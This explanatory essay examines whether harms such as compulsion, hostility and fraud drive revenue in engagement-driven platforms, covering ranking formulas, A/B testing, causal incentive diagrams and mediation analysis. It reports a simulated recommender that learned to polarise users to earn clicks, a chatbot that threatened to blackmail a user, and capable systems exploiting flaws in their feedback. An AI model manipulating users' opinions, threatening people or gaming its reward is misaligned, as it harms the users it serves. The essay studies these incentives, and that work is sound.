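# Harm as the mechanism of engagement-driven business models

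## How does an engagement-driven business make money, and what does its algorithm optimise?

An engagement-driven business earns more as engagement rises, meaning the time people spend on its product and how often they click, reply, share and return. Social networks such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X are familiar examples. They charge most users nothing and sell advertising. Many mobile games and some chatbots are also engagement-driven, but they earn money from subscriptions or in-app purchases. On the large social networks, an algorithm decides what each user sees next because staff could not choose by hand for billions of people.

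A firm that earns more when people enjoy its product has a good reason to improve it. But time spent on a product doesn't measure enjoyment, because people also spend time on things that they regret or that make them angry or anxious. Critics of engagement-driven firms argue that in some products, compulsive use, hostility, dependence or fraud brings in the attention or the payments, so a firm that removed the harm would lose revenue. Judging that claim requires knowing how these firms make money and what they set their algorithms to optimise.

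### From a minute of attention to revenue

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took in $64.60 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Advertising supplied $63.06 billion of that, or 97.6%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

The money comes from advertisers. Each advertiser chooses an audience, names a result it wants, such as an app installation, and states what that result is worth. Meta lets advertisers pay for impressions (single showings of an ad) or for clicks and other actions. When a user opens Facebook or Instagram, software runs an instant auction among the ads aimed at that person. According to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Meta counts billions of these auctions a day.

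Instagram's help pages describe a "total value score" that combines the bid, the estimated chance that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, and a measure of the ad's quality, so the highest bid does not always win.

According to the Instagram page, the ad with the highest total wins the slot. Leaving quality aside, suppose one advertiser bids $10 per installation and the model estimates a 1% chance that this user will install the app. Showing the ad is then worth about 10 cents. If a rival bids $30 but the same user has a 0.2% chance of installing its app, its ad is worth 6 cents and loses.

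Each auction brings in very little, so revenue depends on how many take place. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, write a platform's advertising revenue as a product of four things:

revenue = price of ad attention × ad load × time per user × number of users

Ad load is the amount of advertising per unit of other content. On the Facebook feeds these economists recorded, it was roughly one ad for every eight pieces of content. At that rate, a user who scrolls past 240 items sees about thirty ads, and one who stays for another eighty items sees about ten more.

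Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, lists falling engagement, "including time spent on our products", first among the factors that can reduce advertising revenue. It also warns that worries about safety or well-being can drive users away, so Meta has an incentive to address those worries too. Such lists are good evidence of where a company's money comes from, but lawyers write them to cover every eventuality, so they are weak evidence of what managers do.

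Advertising itself may not be the problem. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues gave Facebook users a browser extension that cut the ads they saw by 82%, and their time on the site rose by only 6%. In the team's simulations, a platform funded by ads earned about as much as one funded by subscriptions and left users better off, because people mind paying money far more than they mind seeing ads. They conclude that the ad-funded model does not appear to persist by exploiting consumers. But they hold content quality constant, and the dispute over harm is largely about how the need for attention affects content.

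Subscription revenue depends on time spent only indirectly. In the same economic model, a subscription firm earns its fee multiplied by its number of members, however long they spend on the service. A heavy user on a flat fee may even cost the firm more to serve. In practice, someone who has stopped opening an app is likely to cancel, so the firm still has reason to watch engagement. It earns the same renewal fee whether subscribers return because they enjoy the app or because they find it hard to stop.

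In-app purchases tie revenue to use more closely. A game may sell extra lives or virtual currency, and a companion app (a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant) may sell extra messages or features. Every session is another chance to make a sale, and an offer may work best when the user feels frustrated or attached.

### How a feed chooses what to show

Content keeps people on a social network, and a ranking algorithm picks the content. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published the code for its "For You" feed, the scrolling page of recommended posts. In August 2026 it added the working numbers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that release, traces a request for a fresh feed through four steps:

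1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. A machine-learning model predicts about sixty things for each candidate, such as the chance that this user will like it, reply to it, share it, mute its author or report it.
3. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the totals, for example by marking down strangers' posts and repeated posts by one author, and sorts. Fifty posts survive, and up to 35 reach the screen after final checks.

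The third step contains the ranking objective, the formula by which a feed scores and orders what it could show:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(report) + …

Here P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight chosen by the firm. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists the August weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights apply to predictions about a single viewer, not to counts of what others have done, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to have any effect.

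Two invented posts show how much one weight can matter. The first is a clear guide to repairing a bicycle, and most users say in a survey that it was worth their time. The second insults cyclists, and few users say they were glad to see it, but many reply. A like has a weight of 1 throughout this example.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
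|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair guide | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Insult | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

With a reply weight of 1, the guide ranks far above the insult. At 4 both posts score 0.24, and at any higher weight, such as 5, the insult comes first. The posts and the users' opinions stay the same throughout, and the formula has no term for those opinions. An engineer may have raised the weight believing that replies meant good conversation. But replies were a proxy, a measurable quantity optimised in place of what is wanted, and the formula counts an angry reply as much as a friendly one.

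Real ranking formulas contain some protection against this. With X's August weights for likes and replies, the guide would score 0.15 and the insult 0.27, but a predicted chance of a report above roughly one in 2,000 would put the insult back below the guide. This protection depends on readers reporting, muting or tapping "not interested", and is much weaker when they stay and argue.

Firms also keep adjusting the weights they give to different kinds of engagement. In Twitter's 2023 formula, a reply weighed as much as 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. In August 2026 it weighed as much as five reposts, though the comparison is loose because the prediction model has also changed. By December 2026, X had code for labelling posts that push people to reply. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, interprets this code as removing the points such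 posts would earn from predicted replies, though he could not confirm that this part was live. Facebook has used weights of the same general kind.

### How a change gets launched

Firms commonly decide whether to adopt a new weight, button or notification by running an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the changed product and the rest do not. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change.

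Teams typically use two kinds of metric to decide whether to launch a change. Target metrics are those the team wants to raise, such as time spent or the share of users who return the next day. Guardrail metrics are those the change may not worsen beyond a set limit, whatever else it improves. Suppose a team raises the reply weight from 1 to 5 for 1% of users. After two weeks, time spent, the target metric, is up 0.5%, and reports, the guardrail metric, are up 0.2%, within the limit of 1%. The team therefore launches the change. Managers can overrule this decision, but a team whose goal for the year is to raise time spent has little reason to ask them to.

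Guardrails cover only what someone thought to measure, and a short test misses slow effects. A feature might increase use for a month but wear people out over a year. A firm can detect such effects with a holdout, a random group of users who don't get the feature for months. Long experiments do not always contradict short ones, though. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a nine-year Facebook experiment in which time spent responded about as little to ad load as it did in their own six-week test.

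Repeatedly shipping only the changes that raise time spent can, over thousands of rounds, build a harmful product that nobody designed. For example, a firm might consider 1,000 changes, each equally likely to make the product slightly more or less useful and, independently, slightly more or less compulsive. Assume that usefulness and compulsion raise time spent by the same amount. About 250 changes will then raise both, 250 will lower both, and in the other 500 the effects on time spent will cancel out. The firm ships only the first 250, all of which make the product more compulsive. The average effect on compulsion across all 1,000 proposals was zero, so the increase comes from the selection.

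Real effects vary in size and measurements are noisy, so the drift would be less regular than in this example. The product also becomes more useful with every launch, which helps explain why the people building it can sincerely believe they are improving it. If the firm could have tested for usefulness directly, it would have shipped about 500 changes, with no average effect on compulsion. The ranking model goes through a similar process automatically. It learns from past behaviour which posts draw replies, and if insults draw them, it will predict replies to insults.

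### The harms in dispute

Five kinds of harm come up repeatedly in arguments about these businesses:

- Compulsive use is use that a person would cut back on reflection but finds hard to stop, often with the help of notifications and feeds that have no end.
- Hostile content covers insults, outrage and abuse, which can hold the attention even of people who dislike them; ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces the concern to findings in social psychology that negative events and emotions affect behaviour disproportionately.
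- Social comparison is the habit of measuring one's own looks, popularity or success against what others post, and feeling worse for it.
- Emotional dependence arises when someone relies on a product, such as a companion app, for comfort or company to the point where stopping is distressing or other relationships suffer.
- Fraud includes scam advertisements, for which the platform may collect money from the swindler; Meta says it is responding to inquiries and lawsuits in several parts of the world over allegedly deceptive ads, including financial scams.

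These harms would raise revenue in different ways. Compulsive use, hostility and social comparison would mostly do so by increasing time spent and replies, and so the number of ads a person sees. Emotional dependence could also keep a person subscribed. A scam advertiser pays the platform directly, so it can be profitable to the platform even if users spend no extra time there. Any of the five harms can also occur in a product that earns nothing from it, so a causal test is needed before accusing a business of profiting from the harm.

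## When is a harm the mechanism rather than a side effect?

A harm is the mechanism of a business when it lies on the causal path from the system's choices to the firm's revenue. The test is whether revenue would fall if the harm were removed and everything else about the product stayed the same. If revenue would hold steady, the harm is a side effect, however serious it is.

Drug makers face a similar problem. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. Some of the benefit may come from the aspirin acting on the disease, so a manufacturer that plans to eliminate the headaches needs to know whether the drug would still work without them.

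The manufacturer would eliminate only the headaches the drug causes, and patients would still get headaches for other reasons. Similarly, the removal test for a social network covers only the compulsion the network adds, not any compulsive habits users already had.

Removing a harm is also different from removing the feature that causes it. If a firm switched off its endless feed, users would lose a convenience as well as a temptation. A fall in revenue would not show whether the money had come from the convenience or the temptation.

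### Four ways that harm and revenue can be related

Suppose an app sends notifications at irregular intervals, and some users start checking it compulsively. Each check shows them more ads. Without the compulsion they would check less often, so the harm lies on the path to revenue:

notifications → compulsive checking → time spent → revenue

Suppose the same notifications also wake some users at night, but these users don't open the app. Their lost sleep is a side effect, because the firm earns nothing from it and could stop sending them notifications after midnight without losing revenue.

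Harm and revenue can also share a cause. For example, the parent of a newborn is awake at 3 a.m., scrolls while feeding the baby, and is exhausted the next day. Night-time use and exhaustion are correlated in the firm's data because the baby causes both. If a relative came over each afternoon so the parent could nap, the exhaustion would ease but the night-time scrolling would continue.

Using a product can also cause a harm that does not lead to more use. Someone who looks down at a phone for three hours a day may get a sore neck, but the soreness does not keep them scrolling, and the network would lose nothing if a phone stand cured it. If a doctor instead told them to spend an hour less on the phone, the network would lose an hour of advertising. A firm can therefore have a financial reason to resist a remedy even when it earns nothing from the harm itself.

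Some harms are both a side effect and a mechanism. Scrolling late at night may make a user lose sleep, and tiredness may then make it harder to put the phone down the next evening. In that case, the lost sleep results from use and also leads to more of it, so it contributes to revenue.

### Drawing the path

Researchers who study the incentives of AI systems draw these relations as causal influence diagrams. A square represents a decision, a diamond represents the utility or reward that the decision-maker tries to maximise, and a circle represents any other relevant variable, such as a user's mood. An arrow means that one node influences another, and an arrow into a square shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing. The arrows never form a loop, so a repeated process needs new nodes for each time step.

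In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who runs a sprinkler because he wants green grass. He would also gain from controlling the weather, since it affects the grass too. But he can influence only what his decision affects, and running the sprinkler doesn't change the weather.

When a decision-maker can influence a variable and can gain reward by doing so, there is an instrumental control incentive on that variable, a term that Everitt introduced with other co-authors in 2021. The diagram supplies a simple criterion. The variable X must lie on a directed path, meaning a chain of arrows that all point forward, from the decision to the reward:

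decision → … → X → … → reward

Everitt and colleagues define the incentive by imagining the decision split into two copies. The first copy affects the world only through X, and the second affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the reward, there is an incentive to control X.

In a content recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the reward is clicks. Posts can lead to clicks in two ways:

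- posts → clicks, when a post suits the opinions the user already has
- posts → user's opinions → later clicks, when a post changes those opinions and so changes what the user clicks next

The second path runs through the user's opinions, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on them, even if its designers only wanted it to find posts that people like.

Designers can remove the incentive by changing the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, discuss a proposal by Everitt and others to model the user's preferences in advance and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, because the changed opinions don't affect its reward. But the preference model can go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a user who became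 interested in politics independently would still see very little political content. Path-specific objectives, which train a system to ignore chosen causal paths, are a related approach.

If a diagram has a path through a variable, an incentive to control that variable is possible but not certain, and without a path there is no incentive. Opinions might be too hard to shift, for example, or shifting them might not produce more clicks. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, which Everitt and colleagues leave to future work. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) warns that it is often unclear which nodes and arrows belong in the diagram, partly because there is no clean boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences.

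The answer also depends on whose decision the square represents. A ranking algorithm may be trained to predict clicks on only the next few posts, too short a horizon for it to gain from making anyone compulsive. But managers also make decisions when they launch whichever version does best in a test lasting weeks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this outer loop of retraining and tuning might push a system towards long-term manipulation even though the algorithm optimises a short-term metric. Compulsion can then be on the path from the firm's decisions to its revenue, even if it is not on any path to the algorithm's reward.

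### Means and foreseen side effects

An incentive can exist without anyone acting on it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, therefore define when an agent, human or artificial, intends an outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

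In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the insurance money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car, though he foresaw that the fire would. The sleep that users lose to a notification they never open is likewise a side effect.

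Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a directed path from decision to utility, the same criterion as for an instrumental control incentive. They also describe a recommender that earns 1 when a user watches a video and 0 otherwise. Half of its users like comedy and half like drama. Users watch any video that matches their taste or is addictive.

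Suppose we add to this model that addictive videos work by producing a craving. A recommender that shows everyone addictive videos earns 1 per user, while one that shows everyone comedy earns 0.5 on average because the drama fans don't watch. But if the drama fans were certain to feel the craving anyway, comedy for everyone would also earn 1, so under the definition the addictive recommender intends the craving. It does not intend any sleep users lose, because making the lost sleep certain would leave the comedy recommender at 0.5.

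The model also allows a recommender that learns each user's taste and shows comedy to comedy fans and drama to drama fans. This recommender also earns 1. So craving can be the mechanism of one product even though the firm could earn just as much from a better one. The removal test holds everything else fixed, so it can't detect that the firm has a harmless alternative.

Researchers can also apply a version of the definition without seeing inside a system. They make an outcome certain and observe whether the system's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 urged them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, the first reply was intended to get the user to seek help.

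In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized that the instructions were for C-4 until the user named it, or that naming it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Either way, the extra sentence changed more than the one thing the researchers wanted to change. A firm faces the same difficulty when it tries to remove a single harm from a product.

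### How much of the revenue runs through the harm?

Many features are both useful and harmful, so the removal test often gives an amount instead of a yes or a no. Suppose a new feature makes an app more useful but also makes some people compulsive, and average use rises from 50 to 56 minutes a day. If every user's compulsion had stayed at its old level, use would have risen only to 52 minutes, so four of the six added minutes depend on the increase in compulsion.

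total effect = 56 − 50 = 6 minutes

effect without the added compulsion = 52 − 50 = 2 minutes

effect that depends on the added compulsion = 56 − 52 = 4 minutes

Two-thirds of the added use therefore comes from the harm. If the price and number of ads per minute stay the same, removing the added compulsion would cut advertising revenue from these users by 4/56, or about 7%. Whether the firm would still want the feature depends on its cost. If running it costs as much as three minutes of advertising brings in, the feature makes money only because of the compulsion.

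Pearl calls the 2-minute figure the natural direct effect, because each user keeps the level of compulsion they would naturally have had without the feature. One could also start from the old product and add only the compulsion. If this raised use to 53 minutes, the effect of compulsion would be 3 minutes instead of 4. The remaining minute arises only when the feature and the compulsion are both present, perhaps because an endless feed gives a compulsive user more to scroll through. The removal test includes this minute in the harm's contribution, since it would disappear along with the harm.

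| Feature | Compulsion | Minutes a day | Does an A/B test show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Old level | 50 | Yes, in the control group |
| On | New level | 56 | Yes, in the test group |
| On | Old level | 52 | No |
| Off | New level | 53 | No |

The last column shows why the split is hard to identify from data. To observe the 52 minutes directly, a firm would need to give people the feature while holding each person's compulsion at what it would have been without it. But nobody can have the feature and lack it at the same time. Pearl notes that comparing two separate groups cannot solve this problem, however carefully researchers randomise them.

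Online shops face the same limit. *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests* (2019) describes changes to a recommendation panel that also lead customers to use the site's search less. An A/B test measures the combined effect on purchases but cannot by itself show how much of it came from the change in searching.

Users who got the feature but did not become more compulsive may differ from the rest in other ways, so comparing the two groups can be misleading. Lonely people, for instance, might be more prone to compulsion and might also spend more time online for unrelated reasons. The comparison would then mix the effects of compulsion and loneliness.

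*Mediation Analysis in Online Experiments at Booking.com* (Öztan, van Havre and colleagues, 2018) shows how wrong an estimate of a direct effect can be. The paper simulates 100,000 visitors to a travel site and a change to the site that led business travellers to make about three bookings each instead of one. The change affected cancellations only by increasing bookings, so its true direct effect was zero. A regression that adjusted for the number of bookings nevertheless attributed 65 of the 384 extra cancellations a day to a direct effect. The regression left out the type of traveller, although business travellers cancelled 14% of their bookings and other visitors 7%. When Öztan and colleagues included it and used a method designed for splitting effects, the estimates of the direct effect fell to about 6 and 1, neither distinguishable from zero.

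That correction worked because they had built the simulation and knew which trait mattered. In a real product, the usual methods depend on an assumption called sequential ignorability. Part of it holds in an A/B test because the firm randomises who gets the feature. The other part requires that, among users in the same group with the same recorded traits, the level of compulsion is as good as random. Nobody randomises compulsion, so this may well be false. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) concedes that the assumption may be too strong in many applied settings. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (Ohnishi and Li, 2026) states that data cannot verify it.

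Analysts can still calculate how wrong an estimate might be. Ohnishi and Li derive a limit on the error that a hidden trait can introduce within each group:

error ≤ √(v × (γ − 1))

In the example, v is the variance in expected daily minutes that comes from the hidden trait, and γ caps how much more common any value of the trait can be among users with a given level of compulsion than among comparable users in the same group. If loneliness shifts expected use with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, v is 25. If γ is 1.25, the limit is then √(25 × 0.25), or 2.5 minutes. The estimate of 52 minutes draws on both groups, so it could be off by as much as twice that, or 5 minutes, which is more than the 4 minutes attributed to the harm.

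A firm could instead try to suppress the compulsion directly and measure how use changes. It is hard to keep everything else fixed, though, because a recommender keeps learning from what users do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a content-moderation campaign made a platform more engaging. The evidence suggests that the recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed their feeds, so the temporary campaign had lasting effects. If the platform had treated the campaign as a removal test, it could have concluded that the moderated content had been holding engagement down, when much of the change came from the recommender's adjustment.

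### A simulated recommender that learned to polarise

Researchers can hold everything else fixed in a simulation because they write the rules. According to *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), simulations can also explore hypothetical cases, but they rely on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere, whereas experiments on live platforms observe real users for short periods and under restrictions from the platforms.

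Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simulation to test whether a recommender would learn to change its users' opinions to get more clicks, which they call user tampering. The recommender showed each simulated user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 for each click. Its input included how many posts it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked, but not the user's opinions.

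The five simulated users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote in a rule for polarisation. Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, their chance of clicking left-wing posts tended to rise, up to 75%. The same rule applied in reverse to right-wing users, but not to the centrist.

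They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much future reward each choice will lead to. With left-wing users, it arrived at a strategy in three stages:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the posts, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts, and the responses revealed what kind of user it had.
2. For most of the second quarter, it showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked.
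3. For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, what that user already liked. The same three stages appeared with simulated users who were not in its training.

The second stage can increase total clicks, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking left-wing posts by 1.1. Seven right-wing posts then raise that chance from 40% to the 75% maximum. Showing them loses about 2.1 clicks, because each has a 10% chance of a click where a left-wing post would have had 40%. Over the last 15 posts, the higher chance adds about 5.3 clicks. If the session ended after only five of those 15 posts, the gain would be under 1.8 clicks, which is less than the loss.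 If each right-wing post multiplied the chance by only 1.02, the gain over all 15 would be about 0.9 clicks, also less than the loss.

The result therefore depends on a polarisation rule that the researchers supplied. They based it on studies in which people who saw a lot of content from the opposing side often became more polarised, but they describe their version as greatly simplified. The simulation also used only five users, three sources and a simpler learning method than large platforms would use. It shows that a recommender can find and exploit this path if it exists and the reward is high enough, but not that any real feed has done so.

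Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the recommender with a crude alternative that chose posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned about as many clicks. They see this as a reason for more concern, because training kept leading to the polarising strategy even though a much less manipulative one was nearly as good. The result could also encourage firms, because they might lose few clicks by giving up deliberate polarisation. But the comparison isn't a clean removal test, because the alternative's random posts also polarise some users by chance. A cleaner test would switch off the polarisation rule, retrain the recommender and count the clicks again.

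### Intention, harm and blame

A harm can pass the removal test without anyone intending it, as when a firm keeps launching whatever raises time spent. Conversely, a designer might try to make an app compulsive and fail. Intention is even harder to establish for AI systems. Carroll and colleagues report no consensus on how to measure it, and they add that a system with an incentive to influence people may never do so, for instance because it has too little data or training.

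The law does not always require intention in Ward and colleagues' sense. Their definition covers what lawyers call direct intent, where the person wants the outcome. Indirect intent covers side effects that are almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers, even if their deaths contribute nothing to the payout. Some laws require no intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom.

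Someone also has to decide what counts as a harm. A program that chooses maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without it. Its causal diagram could look just like that of a recommender that makes people more extreme. Some researchers try to separate good influence from bad by comparing how users changed with how they would have changed without the system. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, "without the system" could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all, and users might have become more polarised in any of these cases.

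Whether a harm is a mechanism or a side effect does not by itself determine blame either. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when those systems behave in unforeseen ways. A firm may also deserve blame for a harm that earns it nothing. If it knows that its notifications wake people who never open the app, it could stop sending them to those people without losing revenue, so continuing is harder to excuse.

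## How does this differ from ordinary misalignment?

An early version of one leading chatbot produced messages threatening to blackmail, hack and expose a user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as an example of misalignment, because nobody intended the messages. This is ordinary misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its own operator wants. A company whose chatbot threatens customers has an obvious reason to fix it.

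When a harm is the mechanism of a business, the system may be giving its operator exactly what it wants, which is revenue, while the user bears the cost. The two situations differ on five points:

| | Ordinary misalignment | Harm as mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goal does the system miss? | The operator's, and often the user's too | The user's |
| Who notices? | The operator, once it measures what it actually wants | Users and outsiders, while the operator's revenue looks healthy |
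| Who gains from a fix? | The operator and the user | The user, at the operator's expense |
| Does better data help? | Yes, if it measures what the operator wants | Only if the operator will give up revenue to act on it |
| What does a more capable optimiser do? | Helps if the objective is right, and makes things worse if it is a poor proxy | Raises revenue and may deepen the harm |

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar distinction. An assistant may favour its developer at the user's expense, for example by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals. It may also harm the user without benefiting anyone, as when the technology breaks.

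The second row matters because firms mostly watch behaviour. According to *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), clicks and retention figures show whether a system achieves its deployer's goals, not whether it supports the user's. A firm could therefore want happy users, watch only clicks, and not notice that they are unhappy. From outside, this honest mistake can look just like a harm the firm keeps for profit.

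### An honest platform that serves its users badly

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modeled such a mistake mathematically. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In an earlier version of the paper, they called the platform "altruistic", since its goal is solely to make users better off, even though it can observe only their behavior.

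Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's judgement counts as what the user really wants. A visit to the platform works as follows:

1. Each item, such as a post or video, is worth v on average to the reflective self. It also costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.
2. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
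3. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
4. Before opening the app, the reflective self forecasts all this and stays away if the visit would leave the user worse off.

Kleinberg and colleagues call q the span of the content and p its "moreishness". For a user who visits, the averages are:

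session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

user's net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the items they watched after they had had enough. Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants ten items on average. The platform then tries increasingly moreish content:

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | User's net benefit |
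|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because the user stays away | 0 | 0 |

The platform can see only session lengths, which rise steadily and look like success until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

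The platform could also have reached 15 items by offering content that held the user's genuine interest for longer. If q rose to about 0.933 with no moreishness, the user would want all 15 items and gain 7.5. Session length alone is not enough to distinguish this platform from the one whose users gain nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a well-meaning outsider's browser plugin would end up favouring whatever is most engaging if it re-ranked the feed using only the user's activity.

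Moreish content can benefit users if they also enjoy it more. If v rises by 0.4 × p in the example, the user's net benefit climbs from 5 to a peak of 6, at a moreishness of 0.5 and a session of 11 items. It then falls, reaching zero when sessions average nearly 19 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's interests only up to 11 items.

Engagement can be a misleading measure of what users gain even when nobody has trouble stopping. Someone who wants to know how to pair earbuds with a phone is best served by one clear video. If that video is worth 3 and the time spent watching it is worth 1, the user gains 2. Ten poor videos of the same length, worth 1.1 each, would make the session ten times as long but leave the user with a gain of only 1.

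Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as possible if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

In the pure case of honest proxy error, the platform gains nothing from the items users don't want and would remove them if it knew about them. To find the error, it would need data other than more records of session length. It could ask users how long they had wanted to stay, or check whether fewer people were visiting while those who came stayed longer. Even a small survey could show whether engagement was a reliable guide to what users want.

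Now suppose the platform sold one advertisement per item. Removing the moreishness would shorten sessions from 15 items to 10 and cut revenue by a third, so the harm would pass the removal test even if the owner sincerely wanted users to be happy. A product can therefore profit from harm that its operator did not intend. Because the removal test shows only whether the harm earns money, it cannot settle whether the system is misaligned, which depends on whether the operator wants what the system is doing.

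The model shows what can happen, but it includes no estimate of moreishness on any real platform. It does establish that long, regretted sessions are not enough to prove a bad motive.

### Functional misalignment

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, extends the idea of proxy error from single users to whole societies. She defines functional misalignment as a structural mismatch between what algorithms optimise, which is predictable behaviour, and what people want, need or value. Three mechanisms produce it:

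1. Fast emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent across people than considered judgements, so they are easier to predict. An algorithm trained on behaviour therefore learns mostly about reactions.
2. What the algorithm shows people affects what they do, and their behaviour becomes its next training data. Small early differences can grow with each round of this loop.
3. Across millions of users, these loops produce effects that nobody chose, such as polarisation, hostility between groups and false impressions of what other people believe.

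The mismatch can arise without any profit motive. Lerman cites MusicLab, a 2006 research project in which participants rated songs by unknown artists. The songs were ranked by earlier downloads, so those that got an early lead by chance became more visible and gained more downloads. A song's popularity varied widely between identical versions of the experiment, and its quality was a poor predictor of its success.

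Lerman calls the misalignment "functional, not intended", because the systems perform as designed. She argues that the harm doesn't come from platforms knowing too little about their users, since more data about impulsive behaviour doesn't reveal what people want on reflection. She also doesn't think more accurate prediction is the cure. A system that perfectly predicts and maximises engagement has succeeded at its task, and better predictions may make the misalignment worse.

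*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes the same point about social media: "The optimizer is not incompetent." The fault is in the objective, which ignores long-term effects and people other than the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes early evidence that more capable AI systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback they receive.

The model of Kleinberg and colleagues shows how this could happen on an honest platform. In the table of session lengths, the user's net benefit is 4 with an optimiser too crude to get past a moreishness of 0.5, but zero with one good enough to find the longest session. If a platform gets worse for its users as its algorithm improves, that is evidence of a bad objective, but it isn't enough to tell whether the operator chose that objective by mistake or for profit.

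In both Lerman's account and the harm-as-mechanism view, the harm comes from a system succeeding at its task. They differ on the role of money. Lerman's definition doesn't mention revenue, so a feed run by a charity could be just as misaligned as the same feed run by an advertising company. On the harm-as-mechanism view, the company, unlike the charity, has a financial reason to keep the harm.

This difference affects the remedy. If the mismatch is only an oversight, pointing it out to the firm could largely fix it. If the firm earns money from it, someone may have to change the firm's incentives. Lerman moves toward this second remedy when she calls for redesigning "the structural incentives that make misalignment the path of least resistance" for platforms that compete for attention. She also argues that adding another term to an engagement formula cannot protect some values, such as stable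 preferences, which need strict limits on the feedback loops. A firm that earns more as those loops strengthen has a reason to resist the limits.

Lerman's paper bases its argument on other people's findings and reports no new experiment. It acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health. It also cites large field experiments in which changes to feeds modestly reduced polarisation without much loss of engagement. Where that is possible, at least some of the polarisation was a side effect that the platforms could have reduced while keeping most of their engagement.

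### Is the difference only one of degree?

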